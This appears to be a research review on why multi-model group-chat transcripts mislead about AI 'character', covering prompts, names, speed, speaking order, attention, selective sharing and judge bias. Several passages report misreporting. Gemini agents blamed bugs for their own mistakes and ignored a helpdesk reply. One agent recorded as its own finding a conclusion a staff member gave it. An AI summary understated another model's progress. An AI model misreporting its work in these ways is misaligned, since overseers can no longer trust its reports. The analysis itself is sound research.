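The models' writing is better evidence than their self-descriptions. GPT-5.4 weighed the other models' remarks one by one, while Kimi wrote a long string of insults with absurd detail. This may be a real difference in style. But because the question included the models' names and was about their "vibes", a reader can't tell whether GPT-5.4 is orderly or was playing an orderly character.

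### El Kandoussi's experiment with prompts and names

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, varied prompts and names in real group conversations. Seven open models took part: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. In most runs, their task was to plan a food-delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline. All ran on Groq's servers, so they shared the same format, error handling and infrastructure.

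The two-line system prompt told each model its nickname, such as Agent-A, that it was in a group chat, and which other agents were in it. It assigned no roles. El Kandoussi also included an eighth member, DeepSeek R1, which Groq had withdrawn from service. Every request to it sent an error notice to the group, so the other models could notice that a member was missing and cover for it.

The experiment comprised 208 runs in 12 series and produced 13,786 messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every message for five behaviours, and a behaviour counted only if both judges had marked it:

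- writing fewer than 15 words with no substance
- commenting on the conversation itself
- assigning a task to another agent by name
- naming at least two specific technologies
- agreeing with an agent by name

A human coder checked 609 messages and agreed with Gemini reasonably well. The average kappa was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

El Kandoussi compared the models by their profiles. A profile is a list of five numbers, one for how often the model shows each behaviour. The similarity of two profiles, *a* and *b*, is their cosine:

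cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅*b*₅) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s five numbers. Because the rates can't be negative, the cosine runs from 0, when two models have no behaviour in common, to 1, when they show the behaviours in the same proportions.

For example, suppose model X assigns tasks in 30 per cent of its messages and names technologies in 40 per cent, while model Y assigns tasks in 40 per cent and names technologies in 30 per cent. Their cosine is (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96. Model Z never assigns tasks, names technologies in 30 per cent of its messages and leaves 40 per cent empty. Its cosine with X is 0.48. A model that did everything half as often as X would have a cosine of 1 with X, because the cosine depends on the mix of behaviours and not on their overall frequency.

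| Series | What El Kandoussi changed | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (baseline with neutral names) | 21 | Average cosine 0.56 |
| B | Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | Average cosine 0.85 |
| C | Real model names | 21 | Average cosine 0.77 |
| K1 | No list of the other agents | 15 | Average cosine 0.56 |
| K2 | No nickname for the model itself | 15 | Average cosine 0.68 |
| K3 | Empty system prompt | 15 | Average cosine 0.89 |
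| F | Each model on its own | 21 | 4.2% of messages showed any of the five behaviours, against 64.3% in A |
| E | Shuffled order of agents | 21 | 3.5 responses to the failed member per run, against about 0.6 in A |

The other four series used a brief in English (21 runs), a festival to plan instead of an app (15 runs), a higher temperature (11 runs) and longer conversations (20 rounds, 11 runs). El Kandoussi doesn't give cosines for these series.

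The eight copies of Llama scored 0.85 rather than 1 because chance makes even identical models vary and each copy has its own place in the conversation. This makes 0.85 a rough benchmark for models that don't differ. The seven different models scored well below it with neutral names, and real names raised their score most of the way to 0.85. With real names, all seven named more technologies and did less assigning and agreeing. With an empty prompt, seven different models looked at least as alike as eight copies of one model.

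With the same models, a researcher would have reported seven distinct characters from the baseline alone and practically none from the empty-prompt series alone.

It's less clear which part of the prompt mattered. Removing the list of other agents made no difference. Removing the model's own nickname raised the cosine to 0.68, but there were so few runs that the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.395).

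### How far those results go

Four of the five behaviours disappeared completely when each model worked alone, and El Kandoussi concludes from this that the profiles emerge from interaction and aren't the models' default behaviour. But two of the four, assigning a task to another agent by name and agreeing with an agent by name, are by definition impossible when there is no other agent. A lone model also has little occasion to write "Got it" or to comment on how the discussion is going.

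Naming technologies is the better test because a model can do it without a partner. The rate fell from 39 per cent in groups to 4 per cent alone, so being in a group did change what the models wrote. A lone model may still have a character, because five flags designed for group work would miss most of what people mean by warmth, humour or caution.

The same definitions may have inflated the similarity in the empty-prompt series. If models without a prompt rarely address each other by name, they can't score for assigning or agreeing, even when they lead or agree without using names. Their profiles then consist mainly of technology talk, and two such profiles have a cosine close to 1. This explanation fits the real-name series less well, because the models used names there. They responded to the failure of "DeepSeek R1" 2.4 times per run, about four times as often as in the baseline.

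The baseline comes from only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. El Kandoussi chose it because it was neither the largest nor the smallest of the group, but that doesn't show how varied copies of the other six models would be. If eight copies of Kimi K2 scored 0.65, for example, the baseline's 0.56 would look much less remarkable.

Claude and Gemini models judged the conversations but did not take part in them. The two GPT-OSS models are open releases from OpenAI, not the GPT models that people use in ChatGPT. The experiment is good evidence that a name or an empty prompt can greatly change how distinct a group of models appears, but it does not measure how much Claude differs from GPT or Gemini.

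The shuffled series could have shown whether each profile stayed with its model when the order changed. For that series, El Kandoussi reports only the responses to the failed member, which were more than five times as frequent as in the baseline.

### Speed and silence

In many group chats, some models reply faster than others, which confounds comparisons between them. Tekofsky, for example, attributed the AI Village's figures on chattiness mostly to response speeds and the harness "instead of any decisions by the models". El Kandoussi avoided differences in speed by using one host.

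Suppose two Village agents each spend one action in 20 on a chat message. One takes six seconds per action, so it completes 600 actions an hour and posts 30 messages. The other takes 30 seconds per action, so it completes 120 and posts six. An observer would call the first agent talkative and the second reserved, although both spend the same share of their actions on chat.

This also weakens the case that talkativeness is a trait of DeepSeek-V3.2 itself. Its message rate was the highest in two different groups, so the other members of any one group are unlikely to be the cause. But DeepSeek worked by typed commands in both groups, so its high rate could be due to either the model or the software.

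Failed requests can also look like character. ampdot wrote on Manifund that Act I frequently hit the usage limits of Anthropic and of Hyperbolic, the company that served its Llama base model. In some of the screenshots, a warning emoji marks a failure. Without one, a bot that stops replying in the middle of an argument may seem to be sulking when its operator has run out of quota. In El Kandoussi's baseline, errors cut Kimi K2's output from an expected 231 or so messages to 124, which a casual reader might have mistaken for shyness. The main results hardly changed when Kimi was excluded.

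Other models can make the same mistake. In the Opper session, Claude and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, both remarked that Kimi K2.6 was missing from the first round. Claude called this "extremely on-brand" for a model still busy with somebody's enormous document, and GLM accused Kimi of ghosting the others. Kimi then gave a full answer in the second round. The transcript doesn't show why Kimi missed the first, but a slow or failed request would be enough to explain it. A reader who didn't know about the software might have taken these jokes about Kimi's personality for observations.

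### Notes that carry a mood forward

A note about a failed request can affect every later conversation, even though the failure itself usually affects only one. A Village agent that had a bad week keeps receiving its own account of that week through its memory notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's long record of supposed bugs is the obvious example, though the Village never ran a copy of Gemini without the notes for comparison.

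Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, ran a comparison of this kind on a much simpler task. Eleven models chose between two tools, one of which had worked in 80 to 93 per cent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had used the better tool, which succeeded or failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the tools' full success records and the result of the earlier run, and chose a tool for the next run.

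After a chance failure, models that were given their own lesson from it chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. Models given an irrelevant note instead did so 0.4 per cent of the time, though they had the same records and knew about the same failure. The lesson changed some later choices even though it added only an interpretation of the failure and no new evidence.

The effect was clear in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3. It was small or absent in the other five, which were three Claude and two GPT models. One could fairly call this a difference in character, since some models seem to draw lessons more hastily or follow them more faithfully. Each model read only the lessons it had written, so Nakayashiki can't tell which of these explains the difference.

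Repeated rewriting can add to the errors in a model's memory. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to start an academy became a statement in a model's memory that she was already building it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's later work, and the agent then draws the same rule from that work and stores it again. Gemini's record of interface errors may have grown in the same way, until an accident from the first week looked like a lasting character trait.

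The harness influences this too, because it contains the instructions for writing notes. When Nakayashiki asked the model, in three added sentences, to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand, the rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. It fell to 3.1 per cent with a different instruction, which was the same for successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. However, the experiment measured tool choice rather than mood, and each model read a single lesson once, whereas Village agents reread their notes continually.

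## Effects of speaking order

Even if every bot in a mixed chat has the same system prompt, runs on the same software and has no saved notes, one model has to answer a question first. That model's context contains the question and whatever came before it. The second model's context also contains the first answer, and the third's contains both earlier answers. A reader who compares the three answers is therefore comparing replies to different texts, and only the first answer is independent of the others.

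Speaking order matters for judging character because it affects what a reply can do. When a group is choosing a restaurant, someone has to suggest one before the others can agree, object or add a detail. A model that usually replies first therefore has more chances to look decisive, while one that usually replies third has more chances to look agreeable or difficult.

### Speaking early and standing late

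Speaking order can affect a conversation in two ways. An early message can influence everything that follows, because all later speakers have it in their contexts. A message's position in the text can also change how much weight a model gives it, even with the same wording. Ordinary chats mix the two effects, because the first message is also the furthest from the end of the text.

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the order in which agents read each other's answers. Several agents running on one model each answered a reasoning question alone. Every agent then received all the answers and replied again, and the researchers varied only the order of those answers. Answers near the end had more influence, even though no agent had spoken earlier than the others. Putting the correct answers last improved accuracy by 22.8 per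 cent for a small Qwen model, on both logic and geometry puzzles, and by 3 to 4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

The last message a model reads also seems to affect its wording. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) gave models the first five turns of existing dialogues and compared each model's reply with each of those turns. The overlap in exact words rose sharply for the last turn, and by more than it did in human replies. If models do the same in group chats, a bot will tend to borrow words from whoever spoke just before it.

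Position doesn't always matter, though. *AMEL* (2026) examined models that judge many items within a single conversation. The accumulated tone of earlier messages shifted their judgements, about twice as much on items where the model was initially unsure. Position within the conversation made no difference. The shift also levelled off early, so a few opening messages in a group chat might be enough to set a tone that later speakers take up.

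### Reversing the order of a debate

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested what happens when an agent speaks early in a debate. Each debate had three agents, two running copies of a weaker model and one running a stronger model. The agents took turns in a fixed order for four rounds, each seeing the whole discussion so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. The experiment used ten pairings of models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Xu and colleagues ran every debate once with the stronger model first and once with it last, keeping the models, questions and procedure the same.

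To measure influence, the researchers needed to know what each side would have answered without a debate. Only the opening answer in the first round is free of the others' influence, so they also put every question to each model alone. They kept the questions on which the two sides disagreed and the debate ended with one side's answer, about 45 per cent of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of those questions on which the debate ended with its answer.

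Suppose the two sides agree on 50 of 100 questions, and on another five the group settles on an answer that neither side gave alone. If the group adopts the strong agent's answer on 27 of the remaining 45, the strong agent's influence is 27/45, or 60 per cent, and the weak agents' is 40 per cent.

| | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% |
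| Weak agents' influence | 41.2% | 20.2% |
| Accuracy of the group's answer | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The strong agent's influence rose by 21 percentage points when it spoke first. This changed the winning side on roughly one question in ten (21 per cent of 45 per cent). But accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, partly because the weak agents were sometimes right.

One order runs weak, weak, strong, weak, weak, strong, and the other runs strong, weak, weak, strong, weak, weak. After the opening, each agent follows the same neighbour in both orders, so they differ only in where the cycle starts and ends. If speaking last had been a bigger advantage than speaking first, the strong agent would have done better when it spoke last.

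The design doesn't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of facing a majority. A strong agent that speaks last has two earlier answers in its context, and these will often agree because they come from copies of one model. In a chat between three different models, the earlier speakers may disagree, and the penalty for speaking last could be smaller.

However, the advantage of going first was larger when the models were closer in ability. When they answered alone, the strong models scored an average of 21 percentage points higher than the weak ones. The advantage grew by about 0.39 points for each point that gap narrowed. The closest pairs were about eight points apart, which implies an advantage of roughly 26 points (21 + 0.39 × 13). People who compare Claude with GPT or Gemini usually pick models of similar ability, so order may matter more in their chats than the average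 result suggests.

Xu and colleagues also gave some agents a personality, and always had the strong agent speak last in these tests. Telling the strong agent to be highly agreeable lowered its influence by 11 points, and telling it to be disagreeable raised its influence by almost 10. Moving the agent from first to last therefore reduced its influence about twice as much as telling it to be agreeable. An observer who knew only which side won could easily mistake an agent that spoke late for a compliant one.

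### Attitudes and disclosure

In a study of political debates, the effect of going first wore off. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used three agents that all ran on Llama 3.2. They played a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics. They made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

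The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. These differences had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

The effect faded here but still showed in the final answers of Xu and colleagues' debates, which may be because of differences in the prompts. The political agents had a standing role to return to, whereas nothing in the instructions for Xu and colleagues' agents tied them to an answer once they had changed it. The closing statements are also an odd place to look for a lasting effect, because Bandaru and colleagues found in a separate test that announcing the end of the debate itself shifted the agents'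 attitudes, especially the Republican's. Either way, an excerpt from the first few minutes of a chat would show the effect of order at its strongest.

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents reveal about their users' calendars. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, had to arrange five meetings one after another, with three participants in each. An agent has to say something about when its user is free, but every detail gives away part of the calendar. After each meeting, the agents reported how their beliefs about one another's calendars had changed. The software counted changes towards the truth as lost privacy, measured in slots, and subtracted a fixed allowance for necessary communication.

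Agents that spoke first in a meeting lost 4.71 slots of privacy on average, compared with 3.78 for the others. The amount of avoidable rescheduling their users had to accept was nearly the same, at 1.84 and 1.86. Zou and colleagues point out that the first speaker often proposes times, or rules them out, before it has any evidence of how much the others will reveal. Six of the seven models lost significantly more privacy when they went first, with the largest increase in Gemini 3 Flash. The increase for the seventh, Llama 4 Maverick, fell just short of significance.

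Speaking order had a small effect compared with some of the differences between models. Each agent took part in three meetings per game, and one that opened all three would have lost about 2.8 more slots than if it had opened none. In the games where every errand was equally hard to move, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 19.2 slots per game and Llama 4 Maverick lost 5.3, a gap far too wide for order to explain. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only 1.6 slots apart. Zou and colleagues balanced how often agents went first, but in a chat without that precaution, order alone could make the more discreet of two such closely matched models look like the less discreet one.

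These three studies measured answers, attitudes and disclosure, not character, so applying their results to warmth, humour or leadership is an inference. The inference is most reasonable for conduct that depends on what others have already written, such as proposing, agreeing, objecting or confiding. It is weaker for habits such as long sentences or formal vocabulary, which a model can show in any position. In El Kandoussi's shuffled-order series, responses to the failed agent rose from about 0.6 to 3.5 per run, which does suggest that order can affect conduct in a group as well as answers.

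### How a chat chooses the next speaker

Whether one model keeps getting the first turn depends on the software's rule for choosing speakers. The simplest rule is a fixed list. In LLM Gateway's *Group Chat*, two to five models speak in the order in which the user selected them. The first model makes a case and the next offers a counterargument, so the second speaker may look contrarian just because of its place in the list. A round lasts five turns, so if two models alternate, the first gets three turns and the second gets two. LLM Gateway advises users who want independent answers to use a separate comparison mode.

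SillyTavern's *Group Chats* describes a similar "list order" in a program for conversations between invented characters. By default, new members join at the top of the list, so the newest member speaks first unless the user moves it.

Drawing the speaking order at random favours no model in the long run, but a single evening may be too short for the draws to even out. If four models are equally likely to open each of ten exchanges, the chance that one of them opens at least five is 31 per cent.

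Many chats give the next turn to whoever the last message mentioned by name. SillyTavern's "natural order" starts with this rule, then gives each unmentioned character a chance to speak. The user sets that chance with a "talkativeness" slider, from 0 to 100 per cent, with a default of 50. If this selects no one, the software picks a character at random. A character set to 90 per cent will speak often whichever model it runs on. One mention can also lead to more, because a model that gets a turn may write something that prompts others to name it again.

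Some software lets a person or another model choose who speaks next. In AG2, a toolkit for building multi-agent programs, a language model acting as manager chooses the next speaker by default, though the toolkit also offers list order, random choice and selection by a human. If the manager tends to call on Claude for difficult questions, Claude will appear to take charge of them.

On a platform like Discord, several bots can reply to the same message without a shared queue, as they could in Act I. The fastest bot's reply then appears first.

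### How the fastest model comes to look like a leader

In this invented example, bots A, B and C take 4, 7 and 12 seconds to write a reply. When Ana posts a question, the software requests a reply from all three and posts the first to arrive. It then discards the unfinished replies and sends new requests to the remaining bots, with the posted message added to their contexts. A always replies first, 4 seconds after the question, followed by B at 11 seconds and C at 23.

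The three models have the same tendencies. If nobody has proposed a plan in answer to Ana's question, each will propose one 80 per cent of the time. If there is already a plan, each will propose a rival 10 per cent of the time and otherwise comment on the existing one. Over an evening, Ana asks 20 separate questions.

| Bot | Chance that no plan exists yet | Chance that the bot proposes one | Expected proposals in 20 questions |
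|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 16 |
| B | 20% | 24% | 4.8 |
| C | 4% | 12.8% | 2.6 |

When B speaks, the chat has no plan only if A hasn't proposed one, so B's chance of proposing one is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24 per cent. By C's turn, there is no plan only if neither A nor B has proposed one, which happens 4 per cent of the time.

Anyone reading the transcript would probably call A the leader and C a follower. Repeating the evening under the same conditions wouldn't correct this, because A would still be the fastest. After five evenings, the expected totals would be 80, 24 and 13 proposals, and the difference would look well established. If each bot took each position equally often, all three would average 7.8 per evening.

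The results also depend on how the software treats unfinished replies. If it posted all three original replies instead of discarding any, each bot would have answered Ana's question without seeing the others' answers, and each would propose a plan 80 per cent of the time. C's plan would still appear eight seconds after A's, so a reader could think C had snubbed A, although A's plan was never in C's context.

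Observers of a natural chat can partly allow for this, because the order of replies in a busy channel varies and a slow server will sometimes make A reply second or third. If A kept proposing rival plans on those occasions, while B and C rarely did so in the same position, that would be much better evidence of a tendency to lead than all of A's opening proposals. In this example, A would do so only 10 per cent of the time, like the others. But if A replied late to only two questions in an evening, an observer would need many evenings to estimate that rate.

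## Unequal human attention and selective sharing

In the example of bots A, B and C, Ana put every question to the whole group. In a real chat, people often pick one bot to talk to and may say different things to another. They later choose which exchanges to share with outsiders. Each of these choices can make similar models look different, even when no model has an advantage in speaking order.

### Whom people address

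In Act I, the three or four people active on a typical day chose their own conversation partners, so one person's taste could matter a great deal. ampdot wrote on Manifund that janus, the most active human member, had interacted with language models mainly through Act I for several weeks. If janus preferred one bot, that bot probably got a large share of the human conversation.

A favourite bot gets more turns because bots usually reply when someone addresses them. It also gets more personal news, running jokes and follow-up questions to respond to, while a neglected bot's context consists mostly of other members' conversations. Someone who reads only the transcript will probably find the favourite sociable and the other bot withdrawn, though the other might have been just as sociable if members had talked to it as much.

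Popularity can still be evidence of character, since people may keep returning to a model because it is good company. But they may also return out of habit, or because the model costs less to run. For example, ampdot had free access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through research programmes but had to pay for others. Comparing how each model answers a person's first message to it can reduce this problem.

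### What people say to each model

During the AI Village's merchandise contest in 2025, Claude Opus 4 spent days posting as a "dark overlord", with evil laughter and announcements about its growing empire. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a visitor to the chat had suggested the persona, and Adam, the Village's director, eventually asked Opus to stop. Anyone who started reading a day after the suggestion would have thought Opus came up with the villain itself. Even AI Digest's profile of the model, *Claude Opus 4*, attributes the persona to Opus's "bizarre sense of theater".

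The episode does reveal something about Opus, because Opus could have ignored the suggestion or dropped the act after one message. But AI Digest doesn't mention any such suggestion to o3 or Gemini, so the episode can't show that Opus is more theatrical than they are. Opus's earlier villainous messages were also in its context and may have prompted the later ones.

Visitors' fake market news allows a fairer comparison of the models, though from only one occasion, because all the agents could read it in the chat. The visitors announced that squirrel merchandise was up 225 per cent and that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned its planned design for a bear T-shirt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed a squirrel shirt.

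Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its own account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which the Village staff checked and annotated. Partway through, the staff closed the chat to the public to see how the agents would manage without human advice. Gemini became distressed after the chat closed. It published its plea for help on the project's 99th day, and two staff members stepped in the next day.

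According to the staff's notes, most of the "bugs" Gemini reported were its own mistakes, although its terminal software did have one real problem. The notes also show that the helpdesk had replied to an email Gemini sent before its plea for help, and that Gemini ignored the reply. Someone who read only Gemini's messages would conclude that its computer was broken and that nobody had answered its calls for help.

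Gemini also broke down under different conditions from the ones the Claudes had handled well. The Claudes had got past some of their early obstacles with help from visitors, which Gemini could no longer get. Opus had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken, until a visitor pointed out that its store name was too long. Viewers had also solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, for both Claudes. After the chat closed, no visitor could tell Gemini that it was clicking in the wrong place. The closure applied to every agent, so it can't by itself explain why only Gemini published a plea, and the ignored email suggests that Gemini's trouble wasn't just a lack of help.

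Gemini's recovery is also hard to interpret. The staff explained the misclicks, restarted the system and, as AI Village recalls, talked with Gemini until it felt better. Gemini might seem resilient to a reader who saw only its later messages. A reader who saw the encouragement might attribute the recovery to that, though the explanation or the restart could have mattered more.

Other evidence also suggests that the distress is a recurring tendency. Tekofsky told Thing of Things that Gemini 2.5's sadness seemed relatively stable and that more people were running into it. Those reports would be stronger evidence if the same people would have been equally likely to mention a sad message from Claude or GPT.

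With the chat closed, the Village's agents get far less human prompting, and Kozobarich and Horwitz liken watching them to observing an animal in the wild. They add that no observation is entirely neutral, as one of their own stories shows. Adam told the agents that the bugs they kept reporting were mostly their own mistakes, and that Gemini models were particularly prone to this. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When that failed, it wrote in its memory that it had debunked them through its own testing, without mentioning Adam. Someone reading those notes would credit Gemini 3 Pro with scepticism that came from Adam.

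### Which exchanges people publish

Many people who form opinions about these models see only excerpts, and people tend to post the memorable ones. One of Act I's supporters on Manifund asked ampdot to share "funny and interesting moments". ampdot linked to some examples, but warned that they didn't capture trends that develop over time.

Selective sharing can make identical models look different. Suppose models A and B each produce a striking message in 1 per cent of their replies, but people talk more to A, so A gives 500 replies while B gives 100. If the replies are independent, the chance that a model produces at least one striking message in *n* replies is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

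| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 100 |
| Expected striking messages | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 99% | 63% |
| Chance of at least three | 88% | 8% |

If members post every striking message, their followers will almost certainly see one from A but have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none from B. Followers may also need a few examples before they call a model strange or profound, and A is about 11 times as likely to supply at least three. Yet both models produce striking messages at the same rate, with 5 in 500 replies from A and 1 in 100 from B. Followers can't work this out because the excerpts don't include the number of ordinary replies.

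Reputation can widen the gap. If members come to expect striking messages from A, they may post 80% of A's but only 40% of B's. The expected number of excerpts is then 4 for A and 0.4 for B, a tenfold difference even though the two models are identical.

Researchers who collect shared conversations have described similar problems. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analyses screenshots posted by chatbot users and warns that they overrepresent extreme and boundary-pushing exchanges. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of publicly shared chats, ChatGPT accounts for more than 70 per cent of the conversations and Claude for less than 1 per cent. The researchers attribute this partly to how users share and partly to their own sampling, and can't separate the two. Neither study measured how selective sharing affects opinions of a model's character.

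Gemini's plea is easy to share without its context. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, quotes it at length, including Gemini's statement that it was "completely isolated". The quotation alone doesn't show that the helpdesk had already replied.

Summaries can have the same effect as excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's summary of the merchandise contest, which reports that Gemini never managed to list a product. According to the staff's notes, Gemini had a store 13 days before the contest ended and listed its T-shirt five days before the end. Gemini's own account mentions four sales. The summary is a better story, and it makes Gemini look more hopeless than it was.

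### Judging with and without names

Even with a complete transcript, a reader who knows which model wrote a message may judge it by the model's reputation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how expectations affect people's ratings. Each of the 162 participants worked with one of six GPT or Claude models, after reading a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family.

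Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but didn't close. The description didn't affect the quality of the finished work.

The descriptions also changed how people wrote to the model. When inventing funny acronyms, people with low expectations sent more collaborative messages, and people with high expectations gave more orders. A model's reputation can therefore affect the conversation as well as how people judge it afterwards. The descriptions were about ability, though, so a reputation for warmth or evasiveness might not have the same effect.

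Some studies have found no effect of labels on human judges. In Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues' *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), five physicians gave AI answers to medical questions a median score of 4 out of 5, whether or not they knew the source. But the two stages used different questions, and in the first the physicians had questioned the models themselves. Participants in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) preferred AI-written relationship advice to human advice even when the labels were false. Those labels distinguished humans from AI, however, and readers of a mixed chat are more likely to have expectations about specific models, such as Claude or Gemini.

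Labels can also sway AI models, which researchers often use as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Gemini chose its own blog posts as the best 45 per cent of the time when the posts were unlabelled, but only 11 per cent of the time when they were correctly labelled. The posts covered only ten titles, so the exact figures may not mean much.

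*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of labels from the effect of writing style. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list, so the sets contained none of the models' own writing. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7. A set labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than the same set labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it.

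Hiding names doesn't always remove the bias. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues' *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to 620 clinical questions with the names hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Revealing the names reduced this by only about 0.09 positions. The judges may have been responding to a familiar style, or to content they would have chosen. Chae and colleagues' results fit the first explanation. In their test without labels, self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

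Researchers can check whether hiding the names worked by asking judges to guess who wrote what. Ozcan and Allaf (2026) did this in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* with three orthodontists who had rated answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. The orthodontists guessed correctly 38 to 47 per cent of the time, not far above the 33 per cent expected by chance. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, experts could tell 98.5 per cent of the time whether a model had access to medical guidelines, even after the researchers removed the citations.

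Style can affect scores even when judges don't recognise the model. Ozcan and Allaf's raters scored Gemini's English answers highest, but those answers were about twice as long as the others, and the lead disappeared after the scores were adjusted for length. Hiding names is harder in a mixed chat, because the members address each other by name and joke about each other's reputations. Preparing a transcript for blind judging would require replacing the names inside the messages as well as beside them, and removing remarks that identify a model.

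### Leading prompts and skilled attention

Critics on the forum LessWrong have also questioned how the circle around janus gets its results. One conceded that some members were better at prompting, but added that badly leading prompts weren't especially rare there. A leading prompt suggests the answer the questioner hopes to get. If someone asks a model why it secretly resents its makers, a resentful reply may show only that the model goes along with the question. The critic gave no examples or counts, so it is unclear how common such prompts are.

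The reply is that skilled, sustained attention brings out behaviour a neutral script would miss, which extends ampdot's case against fixed question sets. A script that puts the same ten questions to every model can't follow up an odd answer, but a person who has talked to a model for weeks may know which odd answers are worth pursuing. Opus's villain persona gives some support to both sides, because it came from a visitor's suggestion and a neutral script would probably never have produced it.

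To make their case, the critics would need to show that the behaviour depends on the prompts. They could take a set of published excerpts, restore the messages that came before them, and have readers who don't know the models mark the prompts that suggest the reply. They could then reword those prompts neutrally, or give the originals to other models. If GPT and Gemini played the dark overlord as readily as Opus, we would learn little about Opus in particular from the persona. If Opus adopted the persona nine times in ten and the others twice in ten, the prompt would still be leading, but the models would differ in how they respond to it.

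The defenders would need to show that the behaviour doesn't depend on one talented questioner or on unequal effort. The same person would have to spend equal time with each model and follow up its odd answers just as patiently, preferably without knowing which model it was. Other skilled people who hadn't heard about the supposed trait should then find it too. If a test with scripted human turns found nothing, that wouldn't prove the defenders wrong, because a script rules out the follow-up questions their claim depends on.

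## How the other models in a conversation change a model's behaviour

Each model in a group chat responds to a different set of other models, even if the prompts are identical, the turns rotate and the humans divide their attention evenly. In a chat with Claude, GPT and Gemini, Claude responds to GPT and Gemini, while GPT responds to Claude and Gemini. Some of the apparent difference between Claude and GPT may therefore come from the models each is responding to.

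In Act I, the bots that imitated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals included base models, and ampdot also reported on Manifund that Gemini took on some of the base models' behaviour. Other agents, which had been "jailbroken" (made to drop their usual restrictions), became more resistant to refusals. According to ampdot, this was because they had observed Sonnet's refusals and reflected on them.

ampdot didn't report how often the base models refused when Sonnet was absent. Some imitation is what one would expect, since a base model continues whatever text it receives, and a page full of refusals makes another refusal likely. But anyone who met Gemini only in that channel could easily have mistaken a habit borrowed from a base model for Gemini's own character.

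### The Social Relations Model

Psychologists have a similar problem with people. If Tom laughs a lot at dinner with Rosa, he may laugh a lot with everyone, Rosa may make everyone laugh, or the two of them may share a sense of humour. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) explains a method for separating these possibilities. Researchers have also applied it to dogs, mice and countries, so the participants don't have to be human.

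For the behaviour of model *i* in a conversation with model *j*, the Social Relations Model is a sum of five terms:

behaviour = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *r*ᵢⱼ + *e*

- *m* is the average over all models and partners.
- *a*ᵢ is the actor effect: how far model *i* differs from the average, whoever it talks to.
- *b*ⱼ is the partner effect: how far model *j* changes the behaviour of whoever talks to it.
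- *r*ᵢⱼ is the relationship effect: what model *i* does with *j* in particular, beyond those two general tendencies.
- *e* is error: the effect of chance on one conversation.

The actor effect is the closest of these to what observers mean by a model's character. In this invented example, models A, B and C each have one conversation with each of the partners X, Y and Z. The figures are the percentages of A's, B's and C's messages that contain a joke.

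| | With X | With Y | With Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| B | 22 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 26 | 20 | 14 | 20 |

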